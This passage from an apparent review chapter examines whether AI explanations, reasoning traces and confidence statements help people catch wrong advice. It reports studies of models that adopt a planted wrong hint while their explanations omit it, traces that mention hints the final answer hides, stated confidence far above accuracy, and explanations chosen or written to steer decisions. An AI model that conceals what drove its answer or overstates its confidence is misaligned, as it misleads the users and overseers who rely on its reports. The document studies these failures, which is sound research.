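Repeat ratings could help decide between these interpretations. The disagreement would reflect stable differences between raters if each rater gave the same answer the same score a month later, and noise if their own scores changed. Some raters did score a subset of items twice, but Nias and colleagues don't give the results.

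Low agreement is not unique to Howard's scales, and rating free text by impression seems to be hard for any rater. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated 90 AI answers to patients' questions, and the reported reliability of the panel's average was 0.49. By the standard conversion formula, that is about 0.16 for a single physician, which is within the range for Howard's scales, though the two statistics are not identical.

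Errors in the ratings could make the main finding, a correlation of 0.54 between polish and grounding, too low or too high. If alpha approximates the reliability of one rating, the average of three or four ratings of grounding has a reliability of only 0.3 to 0.4. Random error of that size normally weakens a correlation, so the real one could be stronger. But the same people scored both qualities, and Nias and colleagues report that overall impressions influenced several scales at once. A rater who liked an answer may have marked up its grounding too, which would make the correlation look stronger than it is. The low average for grounding is more trustworthy, since random disagreement largely cancels out over 240 items.

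Nobody made a decision with these answers, and the raters did not identify which ones were factually wrong, so the study can't show that polished answers with little grounding mislead anyone. Nias and colleagues also don't name the model or describe the raters' expertise. Expertise could matter because a naval officer might find an unstated procedure too obvious to need a source.

### An invented answer, scored and rewritten

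Suppose that the system on the cargo ship writes this about the trawler that it has mistaken for another cargo ship:

> Hold course and speed. The vessel to port is crossing and must give way under the collision rules. Keep monitoring its bearing, and sound five short blasts if it fails to alter course.

A version that states its sources, assumptions and limits could read:

> Hold course and speed if the vessel to port is an ordinary cargo ship, as its position report states. Its crew enters the vessel type by hand, and radar cannot confirm it. A crossing cargo ship to port must give way (collision rules, rule 15), but if the vessel is fishing, this ship must keep clear (rule 18). This system has no camera, so it cannot see lights. Before relying on this advice, look for a green light above a white one, which marks a trawler at work.

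One rater might score the two versions like this:

| Scale | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | 1 | 5 |
| Perceived plausibility | 5 | 5 |
| Comprehension support | 4 | 5 |
| Grounding transparency | 2 | 5 |
| Actionability | 5 | 4 |
| Follow-up worthiness | 2 | 5 |
| Surface quality (mean of plausibility, comprehension support and actionability) | 4.67 | 4.67 |

Both versions get the same surface score, but only the rewritten one gives the officer a reason to look out of the window and tells them what to look for. The scores are also easy to dispute. Another rater could give the original a 3 for grounding because it mentions the collision rules, or a 2 for comprehension support because it doesn't explain why the vessel counts as crossing.

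The rewritten version is 86 words long, compared with 33 for the original, which adds about 14 seconds of reading at an ordinary speed. Nias, Baddol and colleagues, from the same institute, argue that free-form text already burdens people who have to decide under time pressure, and propose a more structured way of delivering the advice. A ship's display could put "vessel type: cargo (unconfirmed)" beside the radar symbol and show the rest only on request.

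A high grounding score also doesn't show that the grounding is true. If the model had made up the position report, the rewritten answer would look just as transparent. Although an officer can check a position report, they can't check in the same way whether the model used it.

### Removing the stated reasons

Researchers test the faithfulness of a model's explanation by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes. One method is to remove something the model cited as a reason. If the answer stays the same, that reason may not have influenced it.

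In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts it gave as reasons. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question in turn and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. In one case, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini listed the facial features among its reasons, but deleting them did not change its answer. Deleting the heart defect did.

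Correct answers did worse on this test than wrong ones. Deletions changed correct answers 21% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then attach plausible reasons.

There are less worrying explanations. Exam cases usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a well-supported correct answer should survive the loss of any one of them. A good doctor would still recognise pneumonia if someone deleted the cough. The test also counts instability as faithfulness, because a model that changes its answer whenever someone asks again will sometimes change it after a deletion, whatever was deleted. Less consistent answers did score higher. The 23.3% figure is good evidence that a doctor can't tell from the cited reasons which facts the answer depends on, but weaker evidence that the reasons are false.

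Bolla and colleagues also warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. The low overlap is weak evidence that the models differ, since a single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% when it answered the same question repeatedly. The measure may mostly reflect differences in wording.

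### Planting a hint

The other method is to add something that should not count as a reason and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. This avoids the problem of overlapping clues because the researchers know what changed the answer.

Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 medical exam questions to three commercial models from 2025, with the line "Hint: the correct answer is option B" or its equivalent. In one condition the hint was always wrong. They asked each model for a few sentences of reasoning with its answer.

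| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

A doctor reading most of these explanations would have seen a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign of where the answer came from. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint more often, but this didn't make its answers more accurate. It chose the hinted answer about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint.

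The hint was unusually blunt, and models trained to follow instructions could reasonably treat it as information from the user. But milder hints occur in hospitals. A triage nurse may write "probably chest infection" in the notes, and a model may adopt that guess and then justify it with the X-ray. The doctor would then take the model's summary for an independent opinion, although it repeats the nurse's guess.

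### Reasoning traces and what users see

The explanations in that experiment were short texts written for the reader. Reasoning models also produce a much longer trace before they answer, which might reveal more. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 general-knowledge and science questions, with six kinds of misleading hint. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged from each trace whether the tested model had acknowledged relying on the hint.

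It found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases overall, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied widely by type of hint. Traces included an acknowledgement in 79.4% of cases for a supposedly leaked answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a false claim that the model had given the same answer before. The last two types had the lowest rates, and they are the nearest equivalents to a colleague's opinion and an earlier entry in the record, the influences a doctor would most expect to meet.

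These percentages depend heavily on the judging method and also vary between tests, so the ranking of models is more informative than any single rate. A second procedure, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three other models, gave 82.6% overall on the same cases. Young also measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39% in an earlier Anthropic test, and attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints.

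A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), took 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the wrong answer suggested by the hint, and compared the trace with the final answer by searching both for words connected with the hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Trace does not** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

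In more than half of the cases, the trace contained a clue that was missing from the answer. The share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

Word-matching probably exaggerates the gap. The search terms included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear by chance in a trace of several thousand words. The prompts also told the models to select one answer, so some final answers may have left out the hint simply because they were short. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects more broadly that a trace can mention a hint without relying on it, for example while checking an answer at the end, and can be faithful without naming the hint. The direction of the result is still hard to explain by these problems, because the reverse pattern, a hint in the answer but not the trace, occurred in only 48 cases.

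Users of the best-known commercial models often can't read the full trace. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the developer interfaces for Claude and OpenAI's models return a short summary of the reasoning instead. A cheaper, less capable model typically writes the summary. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the trace from its representation, the form in which a user sees it.

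The nurse's guess could therefore be lost at several points. The trace might omit it, the summary might reduce it to "considered likely causes of fever", and the final paragraph might cite only the X-ray. Findings about the faithfulness of full traces may not apply to the summary or the final paragraph. A faithful text also may not help its reader, and separate experiments have tested how lay people respond to traces.

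Unfaithful reasons can still be useful. If the paragraph cites a shadow on the X-ray, the doctor can look for it, and a real shadow supports the diagnosis whatever led the model to it. Fok and Weld consider this kind of verification the main value of an explanation. But the doctor can't use an unfaithful reason to predict when the system will fail next. If the system has been repeating nurses' guesses, it will be wrong whenever they are, and its paragraphs about X-rays won't reveal the pattern.

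### Confidence in words and numbers

An answer can warn its reader by expressing doubt. The Howard mean of 2.2 for uncertainty suggests that the answers expressed little doubt, but raters' agreement on that scale, as measured by alpha, was close to chance. It is also unclear how much doubt the situations called for.

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), the researchers supply this missing standard by writing short stories in which the evidence either settles a yes-or-no question or leaves it open. When the question is open, a suitable answer contains a word such as "might", admits ignorance or gives a low certainty score. They describe it as established that language models tend to make flat assertions when the evidence calls for hedging or no answer.

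Other researchers ask a model to state its confidence as a number and compare that with how often it is right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports a test on difficult questions with ten options each. The main models were right only 16% to 29% of the time, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. For one of them, Gemma-3-4B, this works out to roughly 94% confidence and 16% accuracy, when random guessing would score about 10%. A model can therefore be close to guessing and still state near-certainty. These were weak models on a test far beyond them, so the results are limited evidence of how the strongest current models perform on routine cases.

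The same study looked at the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which a developer can sometimes read directly. Gemma's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 50 points on this measure and 78 points for stated confidence. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a literature review that also found stated confidence less reliable than these internal probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. Better prompting has not reliably fixed this. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes earlier work on models such as GPT-4 that found no single way of asking for confidence that worked well across models and datasets.

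A model's stated confidence can also stay steady while its answer changes. In the case of the newborn, GPT-4o-mini gave its answer with a stated confidence of 85 out of 100. When Bolla and colleagues reworded the case three times without changing the clinical details, the model switched to a different answer for one of the versions, and its confidence changed by only 5 points. This is a single example, but a doctor who saw only one version would have had no sign that the answer depended on the wording.

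People also attach very different numbers to words such as "probably". Even if a model consistently used "probably" to mean 70%, some readers would think of 55% and others of 90%. Experiments with readers are needed to find out how such statements affect people's decisions.

A single confidence figure can also appear beside the wrong part of the advice. The system on the cargo ship could reasonably be 95% confident in the give-way rule, but if it showed "95% confident" beside "hold course", the officer couldn't tell from the display that the vessel type is unconfirmed.

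## Experiments with lay people: explanations

Researchers have to watch people make decisions to learn whether believable text leads them to accept wrong advice, because ratings only show whether an answer looks believable. They usually recruit members of the public or students, pay them a small sum and randomly assign them to different displays to measure the effect of changing one feature. The participants usually know much less about their task than a doctor or a ship's officer would, and their mistakes harm nobody.

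### The record before language models

Earlier AI systems explained their advice with technical output. A program that predicted someone's income might list the inputs with the most weight, and one that classified images might colour the regions it had relied on. Researchers hoped that these explanations would help people judge when to trust the system.

The results were mostly disappointing. A 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether it was right or wrong (cited in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026). A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues found that adding technical explanations to a recommendation often failed to improve decisions further (cited in Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*,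 2026). Explanations did help in some experiments, including a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival.

Language models can turn a technical explanation into ordinary prose, which gave researchers a reason to try again. In a 2025 study that Marusich and colleagues describe, members of the public found such prose more convincing than the technical version in at least 90% of cases. They also tended to understand the AI's reasoning much better, but this did not affect whether they agreed with its decisions.

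### Neutral and persuasive narratives

Marusich, of the US Army Research Laboratory, and colleagues tested whether narrative explanations change decisions and whether a more persuasive style changes them further. They recruited 320 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Half used census data to judge whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year, and the other half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a class. For each decision, participants saw a table of facts about the person they were judging and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right between 67% and 76% of the time, depending on the dataset and the prompt. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

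The predictions came in four displays, with 80 people in each.

| Display | What GPT-4o had to write | Reliance compared with the bare prediction | People more accurate than the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | No explanation | – | 30.0% |
| Neutral narrative | An explanation | Higher (p = 0.03) | 31.2% |
| Persuasive narrative | A brief explanation in a persuasive style | Perhaps higher (p < 0.09) | 22.5% |
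| Extreme narrative | A brief explanation in the style of propaganda, with logical fallacies | No clear difference | 23.8% |

One extreme narrative, about a student with no failed classes and two absences, described any doubt as "a baseless attack on this student's evident potential and determination".

The researchers had registered three predictions in advance: that more persuasive text would lower accuracy, increase reliance and weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. The results supported none of them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays (p = 0.44), nor did its link with confidence or the number of people who beat the AI. Reliance did differ, but it was highest with the neutral narrative and lower with the extreme one.

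The neutral narratives were neutral only in tone. The one for the same student listed every favourable fact and added that moderate family relationships did "not appear to be a hindrance". All three kinds of narrative supported the AI's prediction, so the experiment compared one-sided arguments in three styles with no argument. Participants relied on the AI more when they saw an argument, but a more persuasive style did not increase reliance further. This counts against the simplest version of the fluency theory, in which better rhetoric makes people accept more advice. The propaganda may have been too crude to test that theory fairly, but the persuasive style did not increase reliance more than the neutral one either.

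The narratives also gave people nothing new to check, because every fact in them was already in the table. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, as Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed, a display like this should not improve their decisions.

After seeing these results, the researchers analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in all the displays, but the gap was narrower with narratives. With narratives, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. This suggests that narratives made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but the evidence is a pattern in a graph that the researchers did not test for significance.

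The unchanged accuracy is compatible with a narrative that only makes people more willing to accept the AI's predictions, and with one that also worsens their judgement. If the AI is right 70% of the time and a narrative makes people accept 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions, they gain 3.5 points of overall accuracy from the right ones and lose 1.5 from the wrong ones, a net gain of 2 points. With 80 people per display and 20 decisions each, the difference between two displays has a standard error of at least 1.6 points, so the experiment could easily have missed that gain.

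People who saw the extreme narratives also took longer to decide. The timer started only after the full text had appeared, word by word, so the measured times exclude most of the reading. The delay for the officer on the cargo ship would include both the reading time and the extra decision time.

### Reasoning traces, one-sided and two-sided explanations

Palod and colleagues at Arizona State University gave 125 high-school graduates problems that they probably could not solve. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

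Each person saw one of five displays: the answer alone, the answer with the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation of why it might or might not be correct.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | "False trust" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
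| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues do not calculate d′ or c, so the values here come from applying the signal detection formulas to the two acceptance rates. Their main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Someone who accepted answers at random would score 50%.

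Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers "regardless of their correctness", and that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but their figures don't support this. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation, although Palod and colleagues claim in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it. In a footnote, they acknowledge the high figure and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge, which may well be right but means that the explanations helped.

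The acceptance rates support the same conclusion. People who saw a trace accepted 75% of right answers, compared with 60% for those who saw only the answer, and both groups accepted about 54% of wrong answers. The trace group had the highest d′ of the five groups, slightly above that of the group with two-sided explanations. These two groups differed mainly in c. Readers of traces were more willing to accept answers in general, while readers of two-sided explanations were about as cautious as people who saw no explanation. That caution is valuable if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, but it is a separate benefit from better discrimination.

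All of these differences are uncertain. Palod and colleagues' claim about increased false trust requires testing traces and one-sided explanations against the answer alone, but they tested each display only against the two-sided one. People were significantly more likely to accept wrong answers with one-sided explanations than with two-sided ones (p = 0.017), but this difference would not be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. People accepted 45 of 96 wrong answers with the two-sided display and 52 of 96 with the answer alone, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.156). The two-sided display did produce significantly more correct judgements overall than the answer alone (p = 0.032), but traces had practically the same score as the two-sided display. The gap in d′ between traces and the answer alone, the largest in the table, is only about 1.6 times its standard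 error.

Two-sided explanations may not work well in routine use if the reasons against an answer are generic. In the published example, the answer to a calculus problem was correct, and the reasons against it were that someone might misapply the symmetry rule or make an error in the integration. A critic could say the same about almost any calculus answer. A doctor who read "the record may contain an allergy that this summary missed" under every recommendation would probably soon ignore it. If the warning were instead that the system had not read two scanned letters, the doctor would know where to look.

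Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful and 56.5% of the traces, although another model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, with no access to how DeepSeek R1 reached its answers. People judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. In those cases they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time, compared with 36% and 67% when they found the trace unhelpful.

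One possible explanation is that signs of confusion in a full trace help readers judge the answer. Even readers who can't follow the mathematics may notice false starts and changes of direction, many of which a summary would remove. Scores were slightly lower for summaries than for traces, which fits this explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The effect may also depend on what the reader already knows. People who said they knew the answer to a problem judged correctly 80% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer, and 62% to 79% of the time when they also saw an explanation, depending on its type. People who said they could not solve the problem judged correctly 47% of the time with the answer alone, 57% with a two-sided explanation and 59% with a trace. These subgroups are small and self-selected, but the pattern suggests that results from novices may not apply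 to doctors.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran similar comparisons on two very different tasks. The participants, science and engineering students, earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

The first task used visual puzzles in which a person works out which pattern completes a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at first and 3.61 after the AI's answer, then rose significantly to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations therefore made the students more confident in their decisions without making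 them more accurate. In half of the session, the explanations were coloured heatmaps instead of prose. The students had also already answered each puzzle twice before they saw either kind, so the design left little room for explanations to change their answers.

A second experiment avoided this problem by showing everything at once to 100 students in five groups. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Students working alone got 24.6% right, and those with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between the kinds of help. When the AI was wrong, students who had its prose explanation answered correctly only 16% of the time, the lowest rate of any assisted group. The differences between the groups were not quite significant, however (p = 0.055).

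The second task used logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Eighty students in four groups answered ten questions each. The AI, ChatGPT-5, again answered six correctly. One group saw the AI's probability for each option, which is a confidence cue. The other three groups allow a direct comparison of explanations.

| Display | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
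|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |

The model's explanation improved students' decisions both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Greater readiness to accept the AI's advice could not alone explain this. Students who saw the explanation also did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. This is the strongest result in favour of model-written explanations in these experiments, although the students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

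Cohen and colleagues suggest that the match between explanation and task matters. A logic question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can compare them line by line. Someone with a visual puzzle has to translate the explanation back into shapes, much as people in the maze experiments had to match written turns to a drawing. The two tasks also used different models, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

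The expert explanations complicate this account because they were also verbal and on the same task, yet they raised accuracy by only 7 points, compared with 24 for the model's. Cohen and colleagues took them from Bansal's 2021 study. Either the model's explanations helped for some reason besides being verbal, or the groups of 20 students differed by chance. The report of the experiment also gives exactly the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. Marusich and colleagues describe another experiment with LSAT questions, in which half of the language model's answers were wrong and people using them scored 4% lower than the model alone. The gain in the Israeli experiment needs repeating with more people and more questions.

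### Choosing which reasons people see

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, used an algorithm to choose which of a language model's reasons to show people, since a model can produce far more than anyone wants to read. Their participants predicted either a person's income or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A conventional prediction program made a recommendation, and GPT-4 wrote a short note on how each fact about the person might have contributed to it. In the prompt, the researchers told GPT-4 that the study aimed at "enhancing human trust in AI system advice".

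In the first experiment, with 284 people, the notes made no significant difference to accuracy, overreliance or underreliance, whether participants saw them all at once or one at a time in random order.

For the second experiment, with 844 people, Li and colleagues built a system that chose the notes in three steps. It first predicted what the participant would decide alone, and combined this with the program's recommendation to calculate a target decision that was likely to be more accurate than either. It then used data from the first experiment to estimate how each note would change the participant's chance of choosing that target. Finally, it showed the most useful note, updated its estimate after the participant agreed or disagreed, and stopped when no remaining note seemed likely to help. The immediate value of a note was

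log (chance of choosing the target after the note / chance before it)

A note that would raise the chance from 40% to 60% has a value of log 1.5, or about 0.41. A note that would raise it only to 44% has a value of about 0.10. The system also accounted for what it could show afterwards.

The selected notes significantly reduced overreliance on both tasks, compared with the bare recommendation and with every other way of showing the notes. They also raised accuracy on the income task compared with the bare recommendation. On the reoffending task, accuracy was significantly higher than with the other ways of showing the notes, but Li and colleagues report no such gain over the bare recommendation. The selected notes did not significantly reduce underreliance on either task compared with any other form of advice.

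The system worked largely by showing people evidence against the recommendation. On the income task, about half of the notes it chose supported the recommendation when the recommendation was right, compared with 21% when it was wrong. Participants using the system saw about three notes per decision, while those who got notes in random order saw almost five. When the researchers held the number of notes equal in a further experiment, the selected notes still worked better.

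It is less clear that these participants oversaw the decisions better. The system had already selected a target decision and picked reasons that would lead them to it. No group saw the target decision as a plain recommendation, so the experiment can't separate better judgement from obedience to a better adviser. In the doctor's case, such a system would show the clinic letter about penicillin if it had identified amoxicillin as a mistake. Otherwise, it might leave out the letter and show the X-ray instead.

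Li and colleagues call their method a double-edged sword, since anyone who can set its target can steer people towards bad decisions. Other research suggests people would have trouble noticing. In a 2025 study cited by Marusich and colleagues, Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Palod and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which people who saw responses one at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. Beliefs about misinformation are different from decisions about a patient, and a hospital's system would not normally try to deceive its doctors. But when an honest model is wrong, it also argues persuasively for something false, and the reader still has to find the flaw.

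### When explanations help

These results conflict less when we consider whether the explanation exposes an error when the advice is wrong. In a maze, a wrong route goes through a wall. In a logic question, the explanation for a wrong answer must contain a faulty step, which the reader can check against the passage. In the prediction tasks, the explanation for a wrong prediction may contain no faulty step. A student with good attendance and no failed classes may still fail, even if every detail in the narrative supporting a predicted pass was accurate.

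| Task | Can the reader find the error in the explanation? | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mazes with a highlighted route (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Yes, at a glance | Less overreliance |
| Logic questions (Cohen and colleagues) | Often, by comparing it with the passage | Much higher accuracy |
| Visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | With difficulty, by translating words into shapes | No gain in accuracy |
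| Exam problems (Palod and colleagues) | Rarely, because readers lack the knowledge | Small and uncertain gain |
| Income and grades (Marusich and colleagues) | Rarely, because the facts may all be right | More reliance, no gain in accuracy |
| Income and reoffending (Li and colleagues) | Rarely, for the same reason | No clear effect unless an algorithm chose the reasons |

The pattern fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, but it rests on a classification made after the results were known, and the weak effect of the expert explanations doesn't fit it well. A stronger test would use one task and vary only whether the errors are visible in the explanation.

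If this pattern holds, explanations should rarely reveal what a summary omits. The doctor reading the paragraph about amoxicillin is in a similar position to someone reading about the student with good attendance.

### Do the experiments create the overreliance they measure?

Critics could object that the design of laboratory experiments makes overreliance likely, because the experiments contain many planted errors, little is at stake, and participants often can't check anything. Each of these features affects the results differently.

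The AI was wrong on half of the problems in the Arizona experiment and on 40% of the questions in two of the three Israeli ones. A person who generally trusts AI because it is usually right will look careless in these experiments, though the same habit might serve them well elsewhere. In the three-step puzzle experiment, students read on the screen that the AI had been about 76% accurate. That figure was an average across two systems, and the one that wrote the prose explanations had solved only 10 of 16 puzzles. Students who believed the figure would have trusted that system too much through no fault of their own.

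The AI's error rate can change which display looks best, as with the invented displays A and B. At the 50% error rate in the Arizona experiment, people judged about 60% of answers correctly with either traces or two-sided explanations. If they accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would judge 72% correctly with traces, 71% with one-sided explanations, 66% with two-sided ones and 59% with the answer alone. If they accepted every answer, they would judge 90% correctly. These figures are not forecasts, because people would probably accept more answers from a better system.

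Low stakes probably increase overreliance. A participant who loses $0.25 for a mistake has little reason to spend five minutes on a calculus problem, and in the maze experiments a larger bonus reduced overreliance on hard mazes. Li and colleagues offered a $1 bonus only for accuracy above 85%, but the program they supplied was right 76% or 62% of the time, so many participants may have concluded that they could not earn it.

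Participants had no way to check the answers, and this matters most for interpreting the results. Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could not solve, so that differences between displays would come from the explanations. This is a sensible way to isolate an effect, but when participants cannot check an answer, accepting a wrong one is not evidence of automation bias. The design also rules out one of the main ways an explanation could help. A paragraph that mentions a clinic letter may be valuable because it prompts the doctor to open the letter, but participants in these experiments had no source to consult.

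Other features of the experiments probably make people more careful than they would be at work. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each answer was correct and reminded them that a mistake would cost them money. Marusich and colleagues told people after every decision whether they had been right. A busy doctor is not asked that question or given that feedback, and has other patients to think about.

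The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat any single figure, such as the 54% of wrong answers that people accepted when shown no explanation, as an estimate of how often professionals would accept wrong advice. It is a weaker reason to doubt comparisons between displays, because the participants in each group faced the same errors, stakes and limits. But those comparisons could also change if people were able to look things up, particularly for explanations that tell them where to look.

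## Experiments with lay people: confidence, sources and pauses

An explanation gives reasons to accept the advice. A designer can also add a statement of confidence, a link to a source, a warning or a pause, and each should affect checking in a different way. In the rule p × d × L > C, a statement of doubt raises p, the reader's estimate of the chance of an error, while a link lowers C, the effort of checking. A pause makes people think before they have decided whether checking is worth the effort. Any of these could reduce acceptance of wrong advice, but it is harder to do that without also making people less likely to accept correct advice.

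### The model's probabilities and the reader's confidence

When a language model answers a four-option multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each letter. The probability of the chosen letter is a rough guide to whether the answer is right, but readers normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with readers' own estimates of how likely the answers were to be right.

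Their main experiments had 301 participants from the United States. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered exam-style multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

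They used two measures. Expected calibration error sorts the estimates into bands, such as 80% to 90%, and takes the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − actual accuracy|

A value of 0 is perfect. The second measure, AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Unlike d′, which uses only a single decision to accept or reject, AUC uses the whole range of estimates.

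| Model | Measure | Model's own probability | Readers, ordinary explanation | Readers, wording matched to the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

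With ordinary explanations, readers were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were doubtful, but readers did not get this information.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two causes. Developers train models on people's preferences, and because people prefer long, detailed explanations, this training may teach models to write more convincingly than the evidence warrants. A model that has committed to an answer may also simply continue with text that fits that answer.

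In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest version, about 9 words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long version and 0.57 with the briefest, and the statistical test favoured no difference. This supports the fluency theory more clearly than the experiment with persuasive narratives did.

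### Matching the words to the probability

The last column of the table comes from a simulation. Participants had seen answers labelled "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" regardless of the model's probability, and the researchers then kept only the ratings where the label matched that probability. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as matching probabilities up to 65%, "somewhat sure" those from there up to 75%, and "sure" anything higher.

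Readers' discrimination improved for all three models. The gain is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data they used to measure it. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.694 with the chosen cut-offs and 0.649 averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, still above the 0.589 with ordinary explanations.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, given after seeing the model's, more accurate. Most participants didn't know the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who can't find a better one, whereas a doctor who reads "I am not sure about amoxicillin" can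 check the patient's record.

Asking a model to express doubt can also change its answer. In one published example, GPT-3.5 correctly chose option A in a question about two colliding carts. When the researchers then asked for a very short explanation of why it was unsure, it wrote that the carts might have different velocities and that the correct answer was D. A hospital system that generated caveats this way could introduce errors into correct advice.

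### First-person and impersonal doubt

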